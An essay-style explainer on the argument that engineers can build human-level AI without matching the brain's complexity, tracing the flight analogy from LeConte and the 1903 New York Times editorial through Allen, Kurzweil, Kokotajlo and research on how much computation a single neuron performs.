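# The argument that engineering can surpass nature without first matching its complexity

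## What the argument claims and what it is used against

Aeroplanes fly without copying birds. A bird flaps its wings, adjusts their shape from moment to moment, and grows its own feathers, while an aeroplane has rigid wings and a propeller or jet for thrust. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) points out that aeroplanes are far ahead of birds by some measures, since they fly faster, higher and farther, with vastly more cargo. But they cannot dive into the water for a fish or swoop silently on a mouse, and fixed-wing aircraft still hover and manoeuvre less well than flying animals, according to *Biological Engineering* (2025).

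Many writers take a lesson about artificial intelligence (AI) from this history. Engineers outdid birds at carrying people and freight without copying their feathers, flapping or energy efficiency, so perhaps they can match or exceed human intelligence without reproducing the brain. Writers mostly use this lesson to rebut the inference that human-level AI must be far off because the brain is so intricate, mysterious or efficient. That inference is the brain-complexity argument, and the rebuttal is the engineering-precedent argument. Both concern AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. ITPro's *The human brain is far more complex than AI researchers imagine* is a typical example of the brain-complexity argument. It objects to "a grossly oversimplified view" of the brain among people who think general AI is imminent.

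Flight is the standard precedent partly because its physics is easy to state. A wing moving through air turns the air downward, and the air pushes the wing up in return, by Newton's third law. NASA's *What is Lift?* explains that both surfaces of the wing turn the air. NASA uses the Wright brothers' 1903 wing, whose two surfaces had the same length, to refute the popular account that a wing needs a longer upper surface to make the air above it move faster. Anything that turns enough air downward to balance its own weight will stay up, with or without feathers and flapping.

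### The two arguments, step by step

The brain-complexity argument usually turns up as a remark in passing. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, an essay that the research group Center on Long-Term Risk published in 2021, set out its general pattern in order to attack it. In slightly different words:

1. The human brain has some property X that seems important to how it works.
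2. Engineers do not know how to build a machine with X.
3. Natural selection took a very long time to produce brains with X.
4. Therefore human-level AI is not near.

(Kokotajlo's own version concerns transformative AI, which means AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Such a system need not resemble a person.)

Candidates for X are easy to find. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) treats the "neuron" of an artificial network as a dramatic oversimplification of a living neuron, which does far more. In *Hostages* (2026), the mathematician Ernesto Mordecki gives two more candidates. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts, while training a large AI model takes megawatts for months. A person meets perhaps 10<sup>8</sup> to 10<sup>9</sup> words by adulthood, while such a model trains on about 10<sup>13</sup>.

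Even if all of this is true, the conclusion does not follow without two more premises, both of which Kokotajlo asks for: that human-level AI needs X, and that engineers will not work out X soon after they have the other ingredients.

The engineering-precedent argument runs like this:

1. Natural selection produces intricate, efficient and puzzling designs even where a simpler, cruder design would do what people want.
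2. Powered flight shows that people can build the cruder design without first copying or fully understanding the intricate one.
3. So the brain would probably look as intricate as it does whether human-level AI were easy to build or hard.
4. Therefore the brain's intricacy is little evidence about how long human-level AI will take.

The last step is a point about probability. Write "hard" and "easy" for the two possibilities:

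P(hard | intricate brain) / P(easy | intricate brain) = [P(hard) / P(easy)] × [P(intricate brain | hard) / P(intricate brain | easy)]

If the brain would be intricate in either case, the final fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely change. This removes one reason to expect a long wait, without giving any reason to expect a short one.

A critic might ask why no animal ended up with a simple brain if one could do the job. The answer is that natural selection works without a plan and never starts over with a clean design. Offspring differ slightly from their parents, and differences that help an animal survive and breed become more common. By Zador's estimate, this process has repeated across hundreds of millions of years and countless quadrillions of individuals. Each change has to work in the body that already exists, so small useful adjustments build up and become entangled, and nothing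 keeps the result easy for a human to understand.

Animals are also short of energy and time. Kokotajlo imagines a brain ten times larger with a very simple layout, which would use ten times the energy and make birth even harder. Evolution would therefore favour a small brain full of specialised circuits, even if the larger one were just as clever. In Zador's example, a species whose young perform at 98 per cent of adult ability at birth will, other things being equal, outcompete one that starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to learn the rest. Selection therefore produces elaborate inborn wiring. An engineer with ample power and no predators has neither constraint. The absence of large, simple brains from nature is thus only weak evidence that they wouldn't work, though these examples don't prove that they would.

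### Three claims under one slogan

"Engineers need not copy nature" can mean any of the following:

- Nature's design is not the only one that works.
- A simpler design can do the job.
- People can find that simpler design soon.

Each is stronger than the one above it, and people often offer evidence for a weaker claim as though it supported a stronger one.

Hardly anyone disputes that designs other than nature's can achieve flight. *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation*, a 2026 paper, makes the same case for minds. It treats the human brain as one solution for general intelligence, which evolved under particular demands, and concludes that an adaptive machine need not resemble it. That may be right, but the alternatives might all be at least as intricate as the brain.

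Whether a simpler design is good enough depends on the task. Rigid wings and a strong engine are enough for hauling freight across an ocean but useless for catching mice, and Zador thinks that what people demand of an intelligent machine is closer to catching mice.

Only the claim that people can find the simpler design soon bears directly on AI timelines. Leonardo da Vinci drew flying machines around 1500, when a simple aeroplane was already physically possible, but nobody flew one until 1903. The existence of a simple design therefore does not show when people will find it. That depends on how hard the search is and on what the searchers lack, such as a light engine, a means of control or a theory. Kokotajlo suggests that the missing ingredient for AI is computation, and he proposes as a marker the point at which people can train a network as large as the human brain for as long as a human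 lifetime.

John Lienhard's short radio essay *The Airplane as a Bird*, from the University of Houston, shows how easily the claims are confused. Lienhard argues that copying birds kept people on the ground for a long time, because birds were "far too complicated to copy". He then calls the human brain "a far distant target for computer engineers", because nature's methods are still too complex to copy. That follows if the engineers mean to copy the brain, but in his own history of the aeroplane, people succeeded once they stopped copying birds.

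### What "complex" means

Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd wrote that it would take "a great many different concepts" to capture everything people mean by "complexity". Three matter most in this dispute: the number and variety of a thing's parts, the length of the shortest instructions for building it, and how hard people find it to understand. How a bird, an airliner, a brain and a trained neural network compare depends on which meaning is used.

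An artificial neural network is a very large calculation made of small, similar steps. Each node, or "neuron", multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. The weights hold whatever the network has learned. Training sets them by gradient descent, usually starting from random values. The computer runs an example through the network, measures the error, works out which small change to each weight would reduce it, makes those changes and moves on to the next example. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, trained a network of about 600,000 weights to read handwritten digits. Its accuracy rose from 10 per cent, which is chance, to about 98 per cent after some twenty passes through the examples. The large language models behind chatbots learn to predict the next word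 by the same basic method.

A Boeing 747 has approximately six million parts according to NASA's *Boeing 747 History*, though half of them are fasteners according to FlightGlobal. A bird has thousands of feathers and billions of cells. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. Mordecki compares the synapses with the 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> weights of the largest artificial networks, which puts the brain ahead by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. The contrast in variety is starker, since a network's weights are all of one kind, whereas *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (2023) sorts the cells of a mouse brain into 5,322 clusters.

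The first 747 took 75,000 engineering drawings, according to FlightGlobal. A bird grows from the instructions in a genome of roughly a billion letters. The human genome has about three billion, which Zador converts to at most a gigabyte or so, and he shows that this is too little to list the brain's connections. Picking out one target among 10<sup>11</sup> neurons takes log<sub>2</sub>(10<sup>11</sup>) ≈ 37 bits, so 10<sup>14</sup> connections would take 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, hundreds of thousands of times more than the genome can hold. The genome must therefore contain rules for growing the wiring. Shuvaev and colleagues built a small working model of this, in which a network of about 2,000 weights generated the 600,000 weights of a second network that reads digits. The second network got 94 per cent of digits right before any further training. Reading digits is an easy task, but the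 experiment shows that short instructions can produce a large network that works.

For artificial networks the instructions can be shorter still. *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) describes a file of about 200 lines containing everything needed to train and run a small language model, apart from the training data. "This file is the complete algorithm," the programmer Andrej Karpathy wrote in it. Training data can take up far more space than any program, since ten trillion words of text fill tens of terabytes. A grown brain also owes a great deal to a lifetime of sights and sounds that the genome does not contain. The instructions are short only if one excludes this data and counts just what somebody has to think up, which is probably the right measure for a forecast, provided the text and computers are available.

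No one person understands a whole airliner, but every part has an engineer who knows what it is for. People understood bird flight less well before the Wrights flew. Kokotajlo recounts that they watched buzzards glide from horizon to horizon, but few realised that air moves up and down as well as sideways. A working aeroplane doesn't explain how birds fly, because the two use different mechanisms. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) extends this point to AI systems and minds. The brain is even harder to understand, and according to *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026), a complete mathematical understanding of it may never be possible.

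In this respect, large neural networks are like the brain and unlike the airliner, because their makers can read every weight and still struggle to say how the network arrives at an answer. Blake Richards, a neuroscientist who contributed a statement to Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues' *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), lists this difficulty among the major weaknesses of current AI.

It matters which sense of complexity a pessimist has in mind. If the problem is a shortage of parts, the obstacle is computing power, which money can buy. If the instructions have to be long, the obstacle is a lack of ideas, which are much harder to produce on schedule. If the worry is that nobody understands the brain, artificial networks are a counterexample, because people built and used them without understanding them very well either.

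The 747's six million parts also show that mature machines are often complex, so the engineering-precedent argument cannot depend on good machines being simple. Engineers added most of that complexity in the sixty-six years between the Wright brothers' first flight and the 747's in 1969, as they sought range, safety and comfort in machines that already flew. The argument has to be about the first machine that does the job at all, which may be fairly simple. A mature AI system could end up as complex as a brain without that complexity having delayed the first one. The Wright Flyer could not have served an airline, so a forecast has to specify whether it is about the first working machine or a more capable later one.

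People who expect machine intelligence to take a long time think that intelligence depends on much of what evolution built into the brain, and that engineers will have to discover or copy those pieces before a machine can match it. Defenders of the argument think that a simple design with enough computation can do without most of those pieces, or will make the rest easier to find. Others reject the comparison with flight because flight is a narrow task with a compact theory and an obvious test of success, and they doubt that intelligence has these features.

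## The case that a complex brain means a long wait

Scientists used this kind of argument against flying machines long before anyone used it against AI. Joseph LeConte, a geologist at the University of California, published a careful version in *Popular Science Monthly* in 1888. Balloons already flew, so he considered only a "true" flying machine, one that could lift, support and propel itself. He concluded that such a machine was physically impossible.

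### LeConte's fifty-pound limit

LeConte reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Weight outgrows strength as an animal gets bigger, so above some weight no animal can fly.
2. That weight is about fifty pounds. Natural selection has pushed flying animals up to it and never past it.
3. A bird is an "incomparable model" of a flying machine. Nothing that engineers can hope to build will be half as effective for its weight.
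4. So no machine much heavier than fifty pounds will fly.
5. A machine with its fuel and an engineer aboard must weigh at least three or four hundred pounds.
6. So a true flying machine is impossible.

The engineer flying the machine exceeds the weight limit alone. LeConte put the weight of a bird's brain, which does the piloting, at perhaps an ounce, compared with 150 pounds for a person.

The first step is sound. If a bird doubles in every dimension, it weighs eight times as much, but its wing area grows only fourfold, as does the cross-section of its muscles, which sets how hard they can pull. Each square inch of wing carries twice the load. Lift grows with the square of airspeed, so the bird has to fly √2 ≈ 1.4 times as fast to stay up. Power is force times speed, and for a given shape drag is a roughly fixed fraction of weight, so level flight takes about 8 × 1.4 ≈ 11 times the power.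 Eight times as much muscle supplies at best eight times the power, and probably less, because large muscles contract more slowly. Above a certain size, the bird can't take off. The same scaling applies to aeroplanes, which is one reason heavy ones need high speeds and long runways.

LeConte was also right that the first machine would be heavy. The Wright brothers' 1903 Flyer weighed about 605 pounds without its pilot.

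LeConte's mistake was to apply the bird's weight limit to machines. He rated birds and machines on a single scale of effectiveness, and birds did win on most counts. But the scaling argument gives a weight limit only for a particular power-to-weight ratio (the power an engine or muscle delivers divided by its weight). An aeroplane that is less efficient, less reliable and worse at landing than a bird can still lift more than any bird if its engine delivers enough power per pound.

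Animals heavier than fifty pounds have flown. *Quetzalcoatlus*, an extinct flying reptile, probably weighed 200 kilograms (440 pounds) or more, and it flew using muscle. The heaviest living flying bird is therefore a poor guide to how much weight muscle can lift, and a worse guide to how much an engine can.

By the early 1890s Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, had measured the forces on flat surfaces moving through the air and found that one horsepower could hold up as much as 200 pounds. At that rate LeConte's 400-pound machine would need two horsepower, though a real machine would need much more to push its frame and passenger through the air. Langley's experiments led LeConte to give up part of his case in an 1894 sequel.

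### Ten million years of engineering

The *New York Times* editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* used birds to estimate how long human flight would take. It appeared on 9 October 1903, just after Langley's full-size aircraft had fallen into the Potomac. The anonymous writer supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings would need a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and a bird with no wings ten thousand, and reasoned that mathematicians and mechanics might then achieve it "in from one million to ten million years". The Wrights flew 69 days after the editorial appeared, as Funnell (2025) recalls in *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn’t Fly For A Million Years*.

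The passage is partly a joke at Langley's expense, but it also makes an argument. The writer multiplied nature's time by a thousand because engineers seemed worse placed than nature. The writer reasoned that a machine is passive matter and cannot keep trying until it flies, as a bird that wants to fly does. A flying machine must also match its design almost exactly, and workshops cannot shape wood, iron and canvas that precisely. The writer thought nature corrects such errors better than people ever will.

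None of this yields a factor of a thousand, and the remark about trying gets evolution wrong, since a bird's efforts do not give its chicks better wings. The starting figures are also wrong, since flight probably took millions of years to evolve. Correcting them makes the forecast worse, because ten million years times a thousand is ten billion years, most of the age of the universe.

This argument makes the doubtful assumption that engineers search for a design in the way natural selection does, only more slowly. Natural selection takes a generation to test a variation, while an engineer can calculate, test a wing in an afternoon and copy a rival's improvement. Anyone who infers a long wait for AI from the hundreds of millions of years behind the human brain needs some reason to think that the two searches run at comparable speeds. The point about workmanship has held up better, since many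 machines that work on paper fail when built.

### The complexity brake

The best-known modern version of this argument relies on the pace of science instead of the pace of evolution. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published it in MIT Technology Review in 2011 as a response to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil expected a "singularity" around 2045, when machines smarter than people would begin to improve faster than people could follow. He derived the date from what he called the Law of Accelerating Returns, the tendency of computing and similar technologies to improve exponentially.

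Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, replied that faster hardware would not be enough. Somebody also has to write the software, which they thought required a deep scientific understanding of human cognition. They argued that a "complexity brake" slows progress toward that understanding. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and more complicated theories to explain it. Discoveries also come irregularly, so Allen and Greaves argued that knowledge of the brain will not keep pace with improvements in computer chips. In a passage reproduced in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they added that closer study keeps revealing more variation between neurons, which makes the brain harder to understand as knowledge grows.

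The forecasting group AI Impacts broke this reasoning into premises in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*. It read the argument as giving three ways to get the software: understand the brain, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely by 2045. They argued that duplication fails because a scan records the brain's parts but not how they behave. They compared this to simulating a bird's flight, for which "simply having a complete diagram of bird anatomy isn't sufficient" (quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*).

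That is true of simulating a bird, which the Wrights never tried to do. According to Big Think, Allen drew a similar comparison in Forbes, likening engineering a brain to a medieval blacksmith trying to reverse-engineer a jet engine. The blacksmith would surely fail, but one who only wanted to fly would do better to try building a glider.

So the case depends on the third route, building something equivalent from scratch, for which Allen and Greaves offered the least argument. They judged that AI research was far from the goal and not speeding up reliably. As AI Impacts notes, we can't tell from "slow" and "far" whether a field will reach a particular point by a particular date. That would require comparable measures of progress, which the article doesn't provide.

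The neuroscientist Christof Koch, chief scientist at the brain institute that Allen founded, estimated how long it would take to work out all the interactions among a system's parts when every part is different. The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar explains the calculation in Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain*. Koch counted the possible groupings of parts with Bell numbers. The Bell number B<sub>n</sub> is the number of ways to divide n objects into groups, so B<sub>3</sub> = 5 and B<sub>10</sub> = 115,975. A single synaptic terminal contains about a thousand kinds of protein, and Koch's figure for the visual cortex was two million neurons. Even if computers kept improving at the pace of Moore's law, fully analyzing those neurons would take about ten million years.

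That is also the upper figure in the *Times* editorial, though Koch's arithmetic is much better. But nobody building a machine has to answer the question Koch was asking. Koch himself suggested a way around the problem. Engineers group electronic components into modules and then consider only how the modules interact. If the brain divides up in a similar way, the number of combinations falls sharply. Jogalekar thinks it probably does, but he doubts that anyone will find the modules soon and worries that they may shift from moment to moment.

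Kurzweil's reply ran in the same magazine, and *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces much of it. Allen and Greaves had objected that the Law of Accelerating Returns is not a law of physics. Kurzweil answered that a gas behaves predictably as a whole even though each of its particles moves unpredictably. He added that computing kept improving after vacuum tubes stopped shrinking, because researchers moved to another technology. He also argued that the brain cannot have a separate design for every circuit, because the genome could not hold that many designs. He concluded that much of the cortex must repeat a basic pattern-recognising unit, and put the number of copies at about a billion. He denied that he wanted to copy the brain neuron by neuron. He hoped to borrow its methods, and observed that much of AI had advanced with little insight into how brains do the same things.

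The reply is strong against the claim that every circuit needs its own explanation, but weaker on dates, because a smooth trend in the price of computation can't show when someone will have the right idea for a program. Kurzweil's last remark is a stronger objection, because in it he rejects the premise that understanding has to come first. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, rejects the same premise for a different reason, arguing that scanning lets people model systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves had an answer to Cannon, since they doubted that a scan would capture how the parts behave. They had less of an answer to Kurzweil. Engineers have since trained language models that converse and write software, and they did it without a scientific theory of cognition.

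### What a single neuron computes

The neuroscience behind claims of this kind is solid, and over the years it has moved further from the simple artificial neuron. The mouse brain, for example, has thousands of cell clusters. Chemical signalling adds more complexity. A neuron releases transmitter molecules at its synapses, and other substances, such as dopamine, spread more widely and change how whole groups of cells respond. Some changes inside a cell fade within milliseconds and others last far longer, so a neuron's response to an input depends on its recent history.

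A neuron receives most of its input through branching fibres called dendrites. Neuroscientists once treated these more or less as wires that carried signals to the cell body, which added them up. The review *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes how that view changed. In 2003 Poirazi and Mel found that predicting the output of one pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the cortex, took a two-layer artificial neural network. One layer represented the dendritic branches and the other the cell body.

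Later experiments found dendrites that can compute "exclusive or", meaning they respond only when exactly one of two inputs is active. A standard artificial neuron, which fires when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold θ, cannot do this. It would need w<sub>1</sub> > θ and w<sub>2</sub> > θ to respond to either input alone, and θ ≥ 0 to stay silent with no input. But then w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> > θ, so it also fires when both inputs are active. The dendrites can do it because their electrical pulses are strongest when the stimulus just reaches the threshold and weaker when it goes well beyond.

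David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, tried to measure the complexity of a whole neuron in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). They sent patterns of spikes into the synapses of a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of the cortex, and recorded its voltage and output spikes. Then they trained artificial networks to predict that output, millisecond by millisecond, from the same input. They used the size of the network that predicted it well enough as their measure of the neuron's complexity.

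The realistic neuron needed a network with seven layers, while a textbook "point neuron", which just sums its inputs and fires at a threshold, needed one with a single hidden unit. Most of the difference came from the NMDA receptor, a channel that passes much current only if it has received a chemical signal and the voltage around it is already raised. Neighbouring inputs can therefore amplify one another. Without these channels, the simulated neuron needed a network with only one hidden layer.

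Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021) reported the result as five to eight layers, while *In the Spotlight*, from the university's brain research centre, ELSC, reported it as 600 to 900 point neurons. Others soon used the result to compare brains with machines. Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* (2021) suggested thinking of many of the brain's neurons as deep networks themselves. St Jules' *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons* (2021) concluded that people had probably been underestimating the computing power of animal brains.

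But the size of the imitating network depends on the kind of network used. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that the original network had 9.2 million adjustable parameters and that its performance was already close to its ceiling with four layers. A four-layer network in the later work had 31 million parameters, mainly because it divided time into steps of 0.2 milliseconds instead of one. That increase doesn't mean the neuron is three times as complex.

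The biggest revision came from *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023). The 2021 network kept no memory, so it had to reprocess a stretch of recent input for each prediction. The 2023 model has internal quantities that fade at different rates, as voltages and chemical concentrations do in a cell. At each step, a small network combines these with the incoming signals and updates them. On data from the same simulated neuron, the model met the 2021 study's standard for good prediction with about 53,000 parameters. A version that first sums neighbouring inputs, as a dendritic branch does, needed about 8,000.

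| Model imitating the neuron | Parameters for accurate spike prediction |
|---|---|
| Convolutional network of the 2021 study | about 10 million |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | about 266,000 |
| Leaky-memory model | about 53,000 |
| Leaky-memory model with branches | about 8,000 |

The simulated cell had 1,278 input channels, so the smallest model uses about six parameters per input. As a crude extrapolation, ten million parameters for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons would total about 9 × 10<sup>17</sup>, while 8,000 each would total about 7 × 10<sup>14</sup>, which is within the usual range for the number of synapses in the brain. Neither total is a serious estimate, because not every neuron resembles this one. After the revision, counting one weight per synapse looks like a much smaller underestimate than it did in 2021.

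The neuron did not turn out to be simple, though. Spieler and colleagues needed between ten and twenty memory units for accurate predictions, more than neuroscientists' simplified models typically have, and accuracy fell sharply when they removed the layer that lets inputs interact. These results show what is needed to imitate a neuron, but not whether a brain needs everything its neurons can do, which ELSC leaves to future work, much less whether an intelligent machine does.

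### From missing features to a reason for delay

Many statements of the brain-complexity argument list the brain's features and go no further. Kurzweil had made the point about repeated units before, and the biologist PZ Myers answered it in 2010 in Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*. Myers agreed that pyramidal neurons share a common form, but held that each is "as unique as a snowflake" and that the differences matter. They may well matter to the brain's owner, since they could hold that person's memories and skills, but it doesn't follow that an engineer has to know them in advance. The weights of two trained artificial networks also differ almost everywhere, and nobody designs them one by one.

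Similar recent examples include ITPro's article, the 2025 paper on NeuroAI and synthetic biological intelligence, and Mordecki's 2026 comparisons of energy and data. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go further and argue that human-level AI is impossible because nobody can mathematically model systems as complex as the brain.

The brain's energy use gives the pessimists some support. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so selection should tend to remove machinery that does nothing useful. Most of what neuroscientists find in it is probably there because it helps, or once did. But LeConte could have made the same argument about feathers, which aircraft turned out not to need.

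Anyone who forecasts a long wait because the brain has some complex feature has to explain what goes wrong without that feature and why engineers can't make up for it. Engineers can make up for the lack of a dendrite that computes "exclusive or". One standard artificial neuron cannot compute this function, but three in two layers can, so the dendrite saves parts without doing anything that standard neurons cannot do together.

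Energy is also mostly a matter of cost. Ten megawatts for three months is about 22 million kilowatt-hours, thousands of times what a brain uses in twenty years. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about two million dollars, which a large company can pay without much trouble. The gap in energy use would delay AI only if the necessary training runs grew too large for anyone to power or afford.

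Data is a better candidate. By Mordecki's figures, a language model reads at least ten thousand times as many words as a person meets while growing up. That is tolerable where text is plentiful. But some skills leave few written records and some experiments take months, so a learner that needs ten thousand times the experience may run out. On this version of the argument, a shortage of data would hold engineers back unless their systems could learn from little, as the brain does. Its proponents still have to show that this ability depends on the brain's intricacy and that no simpler method would supply it.

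Researchers have begun to test directly how useful complex neurons are. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) introduces networks built from the leaky-memory model, in which the number of neurons and the complexity of each can vary separately. With a fixed number of parameters, a network can have many simple neurons or fewer complex ones, and the paper reports a trade-off between the two. This suggests that complexity inside the neuron is useful but not essential.

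*The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) uses the same kind of network to study a brain-like pattern of wiring, in which the inputs to each neuron follow the layout of the senses. As its title indicates, how much the wiring helps depends on how much each neuron can do. The pessimist can fairly argue from this that if the brain's features work in combination, engineers could try them one at a time, see little benefit and wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

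The easiest version of this argument to check converts the brain's complexity into an amount of computation. Dettmers (2015), a machine-learning researcher, matched the steps by which a neuron processes signals to the parts of a convolutional network. From this he estimated the computing power of the whole brain, compared it with the prospects for supercomputers, and judged a singularity unlikely this century. In his argument, the more computation each neuron does, the bigger the computer needed to match the brain, and the longer it will take to build one.

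It also means that the forecast date moves whenever the estimate does. Suppose the estimated computation needed to imitate a neuron fell by a factor of about 1,250, as the parameter count did between 2021 and 2023. That is a little over ten doublings. If the computing power available to AI developers doubled every two years, a forecast based on the earlier figure would be about twenty years too late. Faster growth would shrink the error.

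## The case that engineers need not match nature's complexity

Most of the first people to compare thinking machines with aeroplanes wanted to settle what the word "intelligent" implies, or where research should begin. People only later used the comparison to argue about when such machines would arrive.

### Early uses of the comparison

In a 1960 paper on attitudes toward intelligent machines, Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argued that a machine can be intelligent without being equivalent to a brain, just as it can fly without being equivalent to a bird. This is a response to people who dismiss machine intelligence because computers are nothing like brains, but it doesn't help predict when an intelligent machine will exist.

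In *Time Is*, a 1964 talk, the American mathematician Howard Campaigne compared the study of people and the study of machines to two crews digging a tunnel from opposite sides of a mountain, not knowing whether they would meet. He preferred to start with the machine and find out what limits it. He cited aviation as a precedent, since the propeller and the internal combustion engine do not exist in nature, and the people who developed them cared more about engines than about imitating birds.

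In his 1967 Turing lecture, *Computers Then and Now*, the British computer pioneer Maurice Wilkes said he thought that engineers who looked to animals for ideas had "usually been misled", citing flapping wings. He expected automatic assembly machines to resemble machine tools more than fingers and thumbs. He was perhaps half right, since many factory robots now have jointed arms, but with grippers or welding tools instead of hands.

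In 1977, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin remarked, "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." He meant that people could build a machine that thinks better than a person without first understanding everything about people. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2024) quotes the remark at the head of a section on other routes to AI. Allen and Greaves asserted the opposite of Fredkin's view in 2011.

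The fullest of these early versions is in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), where Hayes and Ford urged AI researchers to stop treating imitation of humans as their goal. They had some sympathy for the inventors who put beaks on flying machines, because when nobody knows how birds stay up, it makes sense to copy everything and find out which parts matter. But they argued that progress came when people gave up imitation and set themselves functional goals. The Wright brothers treated power, lift, sideways balance and steering as separate problems and solved them one at a time, with the help of box kites, a launching catapult and vertical fins. Hayes and Ford added that nobody could have got the idea of the aerofoil from a bird's wing, which is too flexible and complicated in shape. They said anyone could recognise a gull's wing as an aerofoil once experiments and theory had supplied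 the idea.

That history is a little oversimplified. Hayes and Ford themselves mention Otto Lilienthal, whose gliders flew with wings and tails modelled on bird anatomy. Copying birds helped people learn to fly before they gave it up. The better lesson is that engineers can stop copying partway, once they know which parts matter. Artificial neural networks also began as a crude model of nerve cells, and their developers then kept whatever lowered the error, whether or not brains do anything like it.

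### Shorty and Longs

Kokotajlo turned the comparison into an argument about AI timelines in his 2021 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. Two invented characters, Shorty and Longs, have the same dispute about AI and about flying machines in the late 1800s. In the AI version, Shorty expects human-level AI within a few years of the human-lifetime milestone, when people can train a brain-sized network for the equivalent of a human lifetime. Longs thinks this milestone is nearly irrelevant.

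| | About AI | About flight |
|---|---|---|
| Why Shorty is hopeful | Brains are giant neural networks, so giant artificial networks might match them | Birds are winged creatures that paddle through the air, so winged machines might do the same |
| Differences that Longs lists | Brains seem to learn by another method; a wiring diagram may omit chemistry that matters; brains can reassign regions after damage | Birds flap; a diagram of bones and muscles may omit air seeping between feathers and eddies that the bird senses; birds heal |
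| Shorty's key variables | Network size and training time | Engine power and engine weight |
| Shorty's milestone | A brain-sized network, trained for a human lifetime | An engine with a better power-to-weight ratio than bird muscle |
| What Longs says nobody understands | How brains learn so much from so little data | How birds soar without flapping, and how they steer without crashing |

A key variable is the quantity whose growth is said to determine when a technology becomes possible. Shorty admits that plenty of details will remain after the milestone, but thinks a few years will be enough to work them out. Longs calls this a huge understatement. Evolution needed billions of generations to produce birds and people, Longs argues, and engineers may also have to breed populations of designs and keep the best.

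For AI, that would take an enormous amount of computation. As an illustration, a search that trained a thousand brain-sized networks for a lifetime each, in each of a thousand generations, would use a million times the computation of the milestone, or about twenty doublings.

Longs's list of differences between brains and artificial networks is an objection that a friend sent Kokotajlo after reading a draft. Kokotajlo wrote the version about birds to match it almost phrase for phrase. The parallel counts against the friend's objection, because most of what Longs says about birds was true or at least reasonable in the 1890s, and Longs still got the date of flight wrong. Shorty did well, since in Kokotajlo's data engines caught up with bird muscle at about the time people first flew.

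However, one failure doesn't make a pattern of reasoning worthless. Kokotajlo also wrote both halves of the dialogue, so he chose which fact about birds to compare with which fact about brains. He pairs soaring with learning from little data. An aeroplane can do without soaring by burning more fuel, but it is disputed whether an AI system can do without efficient learning, and the dialogue doesn't settle that.

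### Power in place of ideas

Shorty's "few years" depends on the claim that a working design gets easier to find as the key variable grows. Kokotajlo distinguishes two ways computation can substitute for ideas. Engineers can use it to search for the ideas by automatically trying many network layouts. Or they can make their networks larger and train them longer until a cruder design is good enough. He thinks the second is probably more important.

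Flight shows how this works. To stay level, an aeroplane needs thrust equal to its drag, and drag is its weight divided by its lift-to-drag ratio, L/D. Suppose the engine makes up a fraction f of the aircraft's weight and delivers power p per unit of its own weight, and the propeller turns a fraction η of that power into useful thrust. If v is the slowest speed at which the wings can hold the aircraft up, it can fly level only when

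p × f × η × (L/D) ≥ v

If p doubles, the aircraft can fly with half the lift-to-drag ratio or with a propeller half as good. With an engine a hundred times better, it could fly despite nearly any amount of waste, so far more designs would work.

Kokotajlo argues that better engines make a working design easier to find. If one plausible design in a million works with barely adequate engines, and one in a thousand works with engines ten times better, inventors who picked designs at random would need about a million attempts on average with the barely adequate engines and a thousand with the better ones. He also says that enlarging a bad design does not make it work. Leonardo's flying machine would have stayed on the ground even with an engine a hundred times stronger.

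Kokotajlo's own example of a crude design was flawed, though. He imagined a U-shaped craft with a helicopter rotor on each tip, its weight slung low for balance and a small propeller for steering. Hanging the weight low doesn't steady a hovering craft. When the craft tips, the thrust of the rotors tips with it and still passes through the centre of gravity, so nothing turns the craft upright. Kokotajlo later conceded the mistake but stood by the general point. Drones with several rotors do fly on surplus power, but only because electronics correct the rotors many times a second. The inequality above contains no term for control. Extra power can make up for poor efficiency and lift heavier stabilising gear, but someone still has to devise that gear.

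Computing has better examples, and Wilkes had lived through two of them. Some early computers stored up to 32 words of data end to end as pulses travelling through mercury, and had to wait for the right word to come round. Programmers, including Alan Turing, became skilled at placing each instruction so that it would arrive when needed. Wilkes's group at Cambridge ignored this technique because he expected memories that could reach any word at once, and such memories were later built.

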